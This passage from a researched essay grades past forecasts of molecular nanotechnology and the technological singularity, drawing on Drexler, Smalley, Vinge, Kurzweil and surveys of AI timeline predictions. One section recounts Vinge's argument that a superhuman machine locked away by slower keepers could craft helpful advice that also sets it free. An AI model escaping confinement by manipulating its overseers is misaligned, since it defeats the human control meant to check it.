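4. Ten hours contain 36 periods of that length. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36. If every copy also makes copies, there are 2^36 machines, or about 68.7 billion.

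Drexler's later figures are mostly right too. If the atoms are carbon, one machine weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so the machines together would weigh a ton after 18 hours and more than the Earth after 38, which fits his "less than a day" and "less than two days". He says they would outweigh the Sun and planets four hours later, but it would take about five. He meant this as an illustration and noted that the chemicals would run out long before then.

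This growth is exponential because the doubling time stays at 1,000 seconds. In the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p, p is 1 and c is very large. A world economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles every 23 years, which is roughly 700,000 times as long.

Growth could outpace even this exponential only if the machines improved as well as multiplied, and Drexler expected them to do both. He predicted that companies would design products years before the first assembler existed, so a great deal of new hardware would appear suddenly once it did. Assemblers would also build much faster computers, and artificial intelligence running on them would take over the design work. Drexler argued that even if machines to repair human cells would take people a million years to develop, engineers working a million times faster would finish in one year. This part of the loop depends on machine intelligence at least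 as much as on assemblers.

### When did Drexler expect them?

Drexler was reluctant to give dates and called the ones in his book "mere guesses". He told readers who were thirty in 1986 that the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 would probably keep them alive into the 2040s or 2050s, and that they might then be rejuvenated. But he was sure that assemblers would arrive before industry was completely automatic. Neither has happened. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book, reported Drexler's estimate as under fifty years, or before 2036.

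People kept asking, and his later answers were more definite.

| Year | What Drexler said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Early cell repair machines are likely "within several decades" | None |
| 1992 | Large-scale applications in fifteen years "would not be surprising" | 2007 |
| 1994 | Plan on 20 years for the benefits, but 10 if a competitor might get there first | 2004 to 2014 |
| 1995 | A molecular assembler | 2015 |
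| 2015 | No nanofactory expected in the next ten years, though a focused effort might manage it | After 2025 |

Drexler gave the 1992 answer to Senator Al Gore at a hearing, where he also said that he knew how to calculate the behaviour of a molecular machine but not the progress of a research programme. The two 1994 estimates come from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. More than 23 years later, the institute admitted that nobody was close to such a device and asked whether it always appears to be about 20 years away. The 1995 forecast does not quite fit that pattern, because it kept nearly the same date as the estimate made a year before.

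The 1995 date comes from *Wired* magazine, which asked five experts when various kinds of nanotechnology would arrive. For the molecular assembler, the chemist Richard Smalley said 2000, the chemist Robert Birge 2005, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015 and the materials scientist Donald Brenner 2025. The average was 2011. All five dates have now passed, so all five experts were wrong, though Drexler was more cautious than three of the other four. His year also matched a popular extrapolation. According to a 1993 forecast in the same magazine, preserved in a database at Elon University, the parts of electronic devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015.

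Smalley's answer is surprising because six years later he called the assembler impossible. *Wired* gave the experts only a brief description of it, so he may have had a much simpler device in mind.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In September 2001, *Scientific American* published an issue on nanotechnology. Drexler (2001) predicted in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* that tiny robots would transform manufacturing, and Smalley argued in the same issue that they would not. Drexler replied with open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their final exchange in December 2003.

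Smalley first pointed out that a single assembler forming a billion bonds a second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of material. He accepted that assemblers that copied themselves would solve this problem, since sixty doublings would produce a billion billion of them, so his main objections were about the chemistry.

He called the first of these the fat fingers problem. A chemical reaction depends on perhaps a dozen atoms around the place where the new bond forms. Smalley argued that a machine would need to hold every one of them to control the reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too big to fit. Drexler replied that an assembler wouldn't need such fingers. An enzyme holds the molecules it joins in the right position, and the bonds inside each molecule keep the other atoms in place. An assembler would likewise carry one reactive molecule on the end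 of a tool and press it against the right spot.

The reply is sound, but Drexler also complained that Smalley had attacked an idea he never proposed, which his own book contradicts. It describes "machines able to grasp and position individual atoms" that could build almost anything. Smalley also wrote as if an assembler had to be able to make every possible object, and here Drexler has a better case. In notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he admits using the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading, but points out that the book itself says assemblers could not build everything.

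Smalley's next objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom that bonds to the tool may not come off. Drexler proposed choosing reactions in which the atom or molecule being moved bonds more strongly to the object than to the tool. Experiments have shown that this is possible in some cases, so stickiness limits which reactions will work but doesn't rule out all of them. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University picked up single molecules of carbon monoxide with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can sense and move single atoms, and bonded them to iron atoms on a silver surface. In 2003 researchers in Osaka removed single silicon atoms from a crystal and put others back using only mechanical force.

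By December 2003 Smalley had a better argument. He asked whether assemblers that work like enzymes would also need water, as enzymes do. Cells, which work in water, make wood and bone but not steel or silicon chips. If assemblers don't use water, he asked, what chemistry do they use? Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes or liquids, to bring reactive molecules together. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react as one wishes, and accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

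Drexler had shown that no known law forbids mechanical chemistry, but he had no tested set of reactions that would build a machine. Assembly would also have to be extremely reliable. For an even chance that a billion-atom machine contains no mistakes, the error rate must be below about 7 in 10 billion placements. Designers can tolerate more errors by testing parts and discarding the bad ones, but the tests need machinery too. Stray gas is another problem. Even in a very good laboratory vacuum, gas covers a surface in about three hours if every molecule that hits it sticks.

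In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered the proposal at the request of Congress. It found that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. It also found that nobody could yet say which line of research would lead to them, and recommended funding experiments that tested the models. Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgement after twenty years. The committee was less critical of him than Smalley had been, but it did not support any date for when the factories might be built.

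### Factories without free-living replicators

Drexler later dropped self-replicating assemblers, the part of his proposal that frightened people most. Popular accounts had turned them into swarms of robots that might escape and consume the world, the "gray goo" scenario. In his 2006 introduction, Drexler writes that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. He and Chris Phoenix had argued the same in a 2004 paper. The machines inside such a factory would be fixed in place, like looms in a mill, so they could not escape.

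The change of design removed the free-living replicator but kept the feedback loop, since one factory could still make the parts for another. Open Philanthropy's 2015 notes include a new calculation by Drexler. Molecules spaced a nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second would arrive at a rate of 100 million a second. Drexler divided this rate by 100 to be cautious, and concluded that a factory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. He had given the same copying time in 1986 for a machine smaller than a cell. If he is right, the new design does not change the economic forecast, although people could now stop the growth by not building the next factory.

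The same notes describe a more gradual route to the factory. The first device would be a kind of 3D printer that is made of biological molecules and works in water. Motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre, and the head would uncover chosen sites on a surface so that building blocks drifting in the water could stick there. Later devices would use stiffer materials and less water. Drexler therefore accepted part of Smalley's point about water, at least for the early stages.

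### How far have the first steps got?

Drexler's 1981 argument that designing proteins would be easier than predicting how natural ones fold has held up well. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and it folded almost exactly as designed. Reliable prediction of natural proteins came much later, with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Baker for protein design, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for prediction. In February 2025 Baker's group reported designed enzymes that carry out a reaction with several steps, which earlier attempts had failed to do. Most designed proteins still work as natural ones do, on whatever molecules drift into them.

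DNA has supplied the frameworks that Drexler expected to make from protein. In 2006 Paul Rothemund described DNA origami, a method that uses about 200 short strands of DNA as staples to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape. Laboratories have since used it to make boxes, hinges and a rotating arm steered by electric fields.

Chemists have also made simple devices that position molecules. In 2017, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule whose arm moves a second molecule between two reactive sites. The chemists could choose which of four products it made by changing the order of the moves, but a general assembler would have to make far more.

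The nearest thing to a replicator came in 2023, when researchers from New York University and Ningbo in China reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across. It picks up pieces of DNA, lines them up so that ultraviolet light can join them, and releases the result, which can be a copy of itself that can make further copies. But people have to supply the prepared DNA and change the temperature and light for each cycle. The robot also cannot make its own parts, whereas Drexler's replicator would start from simple chemicals.

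Work with hard materials has gone more slowly. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. Physicists in Sydney have since learned to place phosphorus atoms inside silicon, and in December 2025 the company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor based on nine such atoms. The same year, a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, including Freitas and Merkle, used molecules fixed on a silicon surface to pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a microscope. Proponents of mechanical chemistry had long wanted to achieve this reaction, because removing a hydrogen atom leaves a reactive site where a machine could attach something else.

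None of this comes close to manufacturing. A microscope placing one atom a second, which would be fast, would take 32 years to build a billion-atom machine, compared with Drexler's estimate of 1,000 seconds.

### Physics, money or a lost word?

Some chemists think Drexler's approach is a dead end because atoms are too sticky and erratic for tiny machine tools. They think any working system would have to resemble life, with soft parts, weak bonds and random motion. Nearly all the progress so far has happened in water, which fits this view fairly well. It doesn't prove the view, because researchers who work in water can copy what evolution produced over four billion years, and there is no such model for building with diamond. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, made a more limited criticism that has held up better. He said "assembler" only named something nobody knew how to make, and compared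 the discussion to planning car production in a world without lathes or drills.

Drexler's supporters are more likely to blame politics. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review. Drexler later made it famous with his own meaning, and he says researchers who worked with small particles and thin coatings then found that the label attracted interest. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, traced much of the public's confusion to this use of one name for two fields. When the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, the money went to the materials scientists. The initiative has since spent more than $40 billion, and its definition of nanotechnology covers almost anything between 1 and 100 nanometres, including particles in sun cream.

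According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared for government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that self-copying machines might destroy the world. The institute is not neutral, but Drexler also claims that the American initiative did not spend "one dime" on the idea in those years, and the initiative's early programmes look much as he describes.

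The lost word explains where American money went, but it is a less convincing reason for the failure to build an assembler, because Europe and Asia also had nanotechnology programmes and did not produce one. A few people did pay for the original idea. The software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex in 1997 to build an assembler, but the company ended up selling other products, including tools for drawing patterns on silicon with near-atomic precision. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty £1.7 million to test whether a microscope could build with diamond, as Freitas and Merkle had proposed. His team learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force but built nothing in diamond. Both projects had tiny budgets compared with the American programme, so they show that the problem was hard for small groups but give little evidence of what a large one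 could have done.

Another explanation is that building assemblers required something like the Manhattan Project, and that the United States could no longer run one by the 1980s because, without a frightening enemy, ordinary politics had returned to every large project. But the Manhattan Project began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission, and they knew roughly what they had to build. The National Research Council found no such clarity about assemblers in 2006, so a crash programme might have spent its money on the wrong approach.

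A better explanation seems to be that developers would have had no product to sell along the way. A firm might need ten or twenty years to build a first assembler, and would then use it largely to make better assemblers, which rivals could imitate. Early models would also face strong competition from chip factories and biotechnology. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the first versions of his biomolecular printer would probably matter less than ordinary synthetic biology, so investors had little reason to choose the printer. The techniques that did advance had customers. Drug companies wanted designed proteins, and quantum computing gave people a reason to place phosphorus atoms in silicon. Chips had also kept improving because customers bought them.

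Molecular assemblers may also be possible but further off than predicted. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *My Critique Of Drexler* that people can use the laws of physics to work out what a mature technology could do, but can learn very little from them about how soon it will arrive. Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with a few more centuries of ordinary growth. Hanson guessed that in 27 years the world had made 10 to 30 percent of the progress needed. At a steady pace, it would finish between 2076 and 2256.

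Optimists predicted earlier dates. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected the technology to be in use against poverty and disease by the 2020s. Three years of that decade remain after this one, and no factory of the kind he meant is under construction.

### The marks

The dates Drexler gave between 1992 and 1995 have all passed, so those forecasts were wrong. His vaguer 1986 forecast of "several decades" could still prove correct.

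| Mark | Drexler, 1981–1995 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Miss: no general assembler or nanofactory exists |
| Date | Miss for 2007, 2014 and 2015; open for the book's "several decades" |
| Mechanism | Partial: protein design came first, as he said, but has not led to machines that build with hard materials |
| Loop | Miss by 2015: DNA robots can copy themselves only with prepared parts and human help; open for a working nanofactory |
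| Consequences | Miss by 2015: no cheap abundance, cell repair or gray goo; open after that |

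## How do Vinge's and Kurzweil's singularity forecasts stand?

Drexler expected machines that think a million times faster than people to speed up the design of everything else. Vernor Vinge's forecast was entirely about minds greater than ours, and he gave dates for their arrival. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, later set out a timetable for the same idea. One of Vinge's dates has passed, while Kurzweil's two main dates, 2029 and 2045, are still ahead.

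### From von Neumann to Vinge

In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before. In it, he recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and his sentence contains no date or cause, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

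In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted von Neumann's remark and changed its meaning. He thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, but he himself meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. Without such an intelligence, he wrote, technology would only produce a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed.

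Vinge's argument resembles Good's, but he explained the speed-up by comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than people would bring another speed-up of this kind, and might create their own successors even sooner. Vinge thought a posthuman world might follow within a month or two, or a day or two. He offered no growth equation, and the analogy gives no reason to expect each successor to be as easy to design as the last.

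Vinge did not think governments could stop this, because a country that banned an advance in automation would let someone else have it first. He also rejected Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use their answers. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free.

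### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways to get superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent by themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He saw this variety as a reason for confidence, but the first three depend on better hardware, so all three could have failed together.

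The hardware trend was Vinge's main evidence for the date. In 1992 most participants at a workshop on thinking machines accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or 2002 to 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and the larger one 50, which gives dates of about 2007 and 2042.

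The predicted hardware arrived. Moravec's 1988 book estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second, and the supercomputer ASCI White passed that in 2000. A single AI chip now performs more than a hundred times as many, though at lower precision. Vinge also warned that developing the software would take many false starts, so thinking machines would come only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He was right about the delay, although estimates of the brain's computing power still differ by factors of a thousand or more.

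Vinge was less successful at predicting which route would be easier. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than building an artificial one, and suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998. For some years good teams beat the best programs, but the programs improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing. Brain implants are still mainly medical devices. *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of Vinge's paper, suggests that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke victims. In 2024 the first person with a Neuralink implant controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second.

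Artificial intelligence has advanced furthest of Vinge's four proposed routes to superhuman intelligence, partly because the internet supplied most of the text from which language models learned. Another route was for the internet itself to become superhumanly intelligent, which has not happened.

### 2023 or 2030?

Vinge made two statements about timing, and his reputation as a forecaster depends on which one people quote.

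| | Abstract | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" | Surprise if it happens before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Window closes | March 2023 | End of 2030 |
| Status in December 2026 | Miss | Open |

Vinge made the second statement in response to the writer Charles Platt, who had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge gave calendar years so that the predicted date would not keep getting later as time passed.

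Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in a public archive of AI forecasts, gives the predicted arrival as 2023 and marks the forecast closed and incorrect. The entry does not mention 2030, but it is right about the abstract. Vinge also wrote in the main text that he believed superhuman intelligence would be created during the next thirty years, and it was not. A defender of the abstract could argue that the means did exist in 2023, if somebody soon builds a superhuman machine by enlarging that year's language models.

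Vinge's two statements are compatible if he meant that the event was likely by 2023 and very likely by 2030. The first date has passed without the event, but the forecast remains open until the second, so quoting either date alone is misleading.

We can already partly judge Vinge's wider window. Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge, who died in March 2024, meant a 5 percent chance that the machine would arrive before the window and a 5 percent chance after it, with the other 90 percent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. He would then have given about a 19 percent chance that the machine would still not exist at the end of 2026. A rival who gave that outcome a 90 percent chance is ahead by almost 5 to 1, though the machine could still arrive by 2030.

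### Hanson's symposium

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, including Good and Drexler. Thirteen did, though neither Good nor Drexler was among them, and a two-week discussion on a mailing list followed.

Unlike the doubters Vinge was used to, these critics mostly accepted that a machine could match a human mind, but they objected to his claim that the world after the singularity was unknowable. Hanson complained that the word had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. He thought the future became gradually harder to foresee, with no point beyond which nothing could be foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if nothing about the outcome was knowable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it better. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, and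 said that Hanson's view had come to seem more plausible to him. He was most confident of a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", but he still intuitively favoured the stronger one.

The speed of the change was harder to settle. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether faster processors mean faster progress. Hanson noted that growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become much faster without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter, but that once they did most of it, problem-solving ability could grow as fast as computing power. Hanson answered that this would mean a doubling about every two years. An economy growing at that rate would expand by 41 percent a year,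 which is extraordinarily fast but still a steady exponential, and far slower than Vinge's month or two.

Max More, another philosopher, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superhuman machine would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Vinge had partly anticipated this objection by distinguishing weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in quality. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. But the distinction also supports More's view, because it implies that speeding up a human-level machine would not be enough to produce strong superhumanity.

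Alexander Chislenko objected to this kind of forecast, suggesting that forecasters always pick whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. They had extrapolated population and then energy use, and both had slowed. They turned next to expansion into space, and moved on to computers before space expansion had time to slow. Vinge agreed that this happens, but thought computing was different because it had a plausible causal link to superhuman intelligence. That is a fair answer to the charge that he had picked a curve at random, though it doesn't show how much computing is enough.

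When pressed, Vinge ranked a very rapid takeoff first among his scenarios and no singularity at all second, and called it foolish to bet. Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes once superhuman minds exist, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about when such minds would arrive or how fast change would follow.

### The signs, checked against 2026

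Vinge was more helpful about what people should see beforehand. He named some signs in 1993 and others in his replies to the symposium.

| Sign | What has happened | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation reaches higher and higher jobs (1993) | AI drafts code, translations and legal documents, usually with people checking | Partly |
| True, lasting technological unemployment (1993 and 1998) | US unemployment was a little over 4 percent in 2025 | No |
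| Radical ideas spread ever faster (1993) | ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, but many other ideas still take decades | Partly |
| The singularity becomes a commonplace notion (1993) | In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" | Yes |
| Other artists share the science-fiction writers' difficulty in staying ahead of technology (1993) | Anyone can produce film effects by describing them | Partly |
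| Large software becomes unpredictable and "biological" (1998) | Developers train neural networks instead of writing their rules, and study them much as biologists study animals | Yes |
| Leading research groups no longer lack talented people (1998) | AI companies compete for researchers with enormous pay offers | No |

The most impressive of Vinge's signs is the biological one. He wrote that he would bet against a singularity if engineers kept designing software line by line. If they turned to less predictable methods, he expected that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems would be best described in animal or biological terms. That meant by 2013, when neural networks had only begun to dominate, so he was several years early.

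The two missing signs are more directly tied to the feedback loop than most of the others. If machines could replace researchers, a laboratory could buy more machines instead of competing to hire people, and lasting unemployment would be evidence of the same replacement across the economy. Most of the signs that have appeared could also accompany fast but ordinary progress. In 1962, for example, Donald Michael saw automation reaching middle managers.

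Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity were never going to happen. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. People would have excellent machines, perhaps with digital sound and pictures that seemed perfectly natural, but nothing would ever wake up. The period would look like both a golden age and the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

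Part of this happened. Single-processor speeds stalled around 2005, but the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors in parallel. Software now does much of the detailed work of chip design.

In 1998 Vinge suggested a different obstacle by imagining an essay written in 2050 on why the singularity had obviously been impossible. The essay would cite "Murphy's Counterpoint", a supposed law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same amount. Vinge said he was not claiming the law was true. If it were, exponential growth in hardware would improve software only linearly, and there would be no runaway. Linear improvement can still pass the human level, however. Chess programs gained a roughly fixed number of rating points from each doubling of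 speed, and they overtook the world champion.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil gave the numbers that Vinge had avoided. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of technology helps build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. Any one technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually slows, but another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors.

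In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His arithmetic counts the first decade at twice that rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, which gives 20,460 years. This is only exponential growth. For computing, he claimed something faster:

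dW/dt = c·e^(at)·W

W represents knowledge of how to compute, and e^(at) represents the exponentially growing resources that people spend on it. W's growth rate therefore grows exponentially, so W outpaces every ordinary exponential, though it never becomes infinite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) likewise compared his singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. But the acceleration in this equation comes from the extra spending. With fixed resources, W would grow only exponentially, so the model fails the test of self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues proposed.

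In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them by 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) checks his figures for computing. He predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, but by his own data it bought about a hundredth of that. He predicted 10^26 for the mid-2040s. To reach that by 2045 from the actual 2023 level, computing per dollar would have to double every six or seven months. By his account, it was doubling about once a year in 2001, and its growth has slowed since then.

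The wider economy did not accelerate either, since American productivity growth slowed again after 2004. Gains in human life expectancy also did not accelerate as Kurzweil predicted. In 2001 he claimed that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, so that people's remaining years would increase as they aged. He later moved this turning point to 2029. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001 and 79 in 2024.

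The shortfall in cheap computing doesn't rule out the 2029 forecast, because AI companies made up for it by spending far more and finding better methods. Kurzweil has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a version of the Turing test by that date. In the test, judges try to tell the machine from people by conversation. The rules call for three judges to question each candidate for two hours. In a test that researchers in San Diego reported in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but they had only five minutes.

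Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is further from coming true. It requires a brain-computer link with at least a few million channels, and Neuralink's first implant had about a thousand.

### Grading the predictions of 1999

Kurzweil's earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), lists predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the book for his work on famous AI predictions, divided each list into individual claims and asked volunteers from the website LessWrong to grade them. For the 2019 list, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong asked them to judge the claims against the world of 2019, not 2020, when the pandemic had made remote meetings and classes normal.

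| | For 2009 | For 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 172 | 105 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 24% |
| Impossible to decide | 12% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 67% |

The results for 2019 add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Only half of the 24 percent were plainly true, while 52 percent of the predictions were plainly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. All the graders rejected five claims, among them that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing simulation of touch would be widely available. They rated the claim that society would still have an underclass as the most accurate. They also gave high marks to his much harder forecast that privacy would be a major political issue even with nearly unbreakable encryption.

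Kurzweil gave himself a score of 86 percent. He counted 115 of his 147 predictions as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning they came true a year or two late. Without those 12, his score would be 78 percent, still nearly twice the score the volunteers gave his predictions for 2009.

Part of the gap between scores comes from how graders divide the text. If three of a paragraph's four claims come true, it scores 75 percent when graders count each claim separately and zero when they require all four to be right. Grammar also contributes, because a sentence that computers "are" something could mean that they always, usually or sometimes are, according to a discussion of Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*. One strict outside check of a published list of Kurzweil's predictions found 7 percent correct.

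Kurzweil also had a commercial interest in a high score. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the Singularity University, which he co-founded to teach accelerating returns, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. Armstrong's numbers are the best available because they come from many graders who had not written the claims themselves, although LessWrong readers are not a random sample.

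Kurzweil's past errors don't give a reliable way to correct his date for human-level AI, because they were not uniform. His forecasts about virtual reality did much worse than those about privacy. Many of the claims that were false in 2009 had come true by about 2020, so some readers concluded that he is right about the direction and wrong about the pace. Human-level AI would arrive in 2039 if he is always ten years early, or in 2059 if his thirty-year forecast of 1999 takes twice as long as he expected.

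### The marks

| Mark | Vinge, 1993 | Kurzweil, 1999–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partial: machines surpass people at many tasks, but no general superhuman intelligence exists | Partial: a quarter of the 2019 claims came true; open for human-level AI |
| Date | Miss for 2023; open for 2005–2030 | Miss for most of 2019; open for 2029 and 2045 |
| Mechanism | Partial: better hardware led to powerful AI, but the human-computer route was not easier | Partial: cheaper computing helped, but it fell a hundredfold short of his figure for 2023 |
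| Loop | Miss by 2023; open until 2030 | Miss so far: computing per dollar and productivity did not keep speeding up; open until 2045 |
| Consequences | Miss by 2023: the human era has not ended; open until 2030 | Miss for lifespans by 2011; open for merging with machines |

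## Do forecasts of machine intelligence fail in a regular way?

Charles Platt complained to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years. Many people think they have seen this pattern, and they usually describe it as human-level AI always being about twenty years away. If forecasters did err this regularly, readers could correct a new forecast by adding a few decades. Famous cases can't show whether they do. Good's best guess slipped by two years for every year that passed between 1962 and 1970, but people remember him because he was striking, and he may not have been typical. Several researchers have therefore collected forecasts in bulk. Most of these forecasts date a machine with human abilities and leave out self-improvement, so they bear on the capability and date marks but not on the loop.

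### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the best-known collection of AI predictions for the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 about when a machine with roughly human abilities would exist.

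Armstrong reduced each of these forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgement because they could mean a range with its midpoint fifteen years away or an end date thirty years away.

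The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, uses a different rule, recording the earliest year by which a forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not. The group also cut the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. On this shorter list, the median date is 2030 under Armstrong's rule and 2037 under AI Impacts' rule. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, who were often fifty years apart.

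### Is it always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala split the 95 forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert forecasts (34 percent) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this cluster weak evidence for the popular saying but thought the similarity of the two groups was more damning, because it suggested that experts knew nothing useful about when AI would arrive.

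The comparison between experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. I. J. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did.

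| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. People who work on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may know more about it, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to choose that work. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but still thinks experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely, many have already been wrong, and the task gives them little chance to learn. The last point comes from psychologists' finding that expert judgement works best with quick feedback, whereas people who forecast AI may wait decades to find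 out whether they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the whole set. Both groups had a similar spread of predicted times to AI, so they inferred that recent forecasts probably shared the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed forecasts are not a fair sample of old ones. If in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person had predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty, six of the nine forecasts would have failed by the end of 2010. Half of those six would be ten-year forecasts, compared with a third of all nine. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter timelines than the whole set. If they don't, recent forecasters must have made different kinds of predictions from earlier ones.

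Forecasters looked about equally far ahead before and after 2000, which supports the saying. But all six forecasts from before 1980 looked less far ahead than the overall median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be about 1 in 64.

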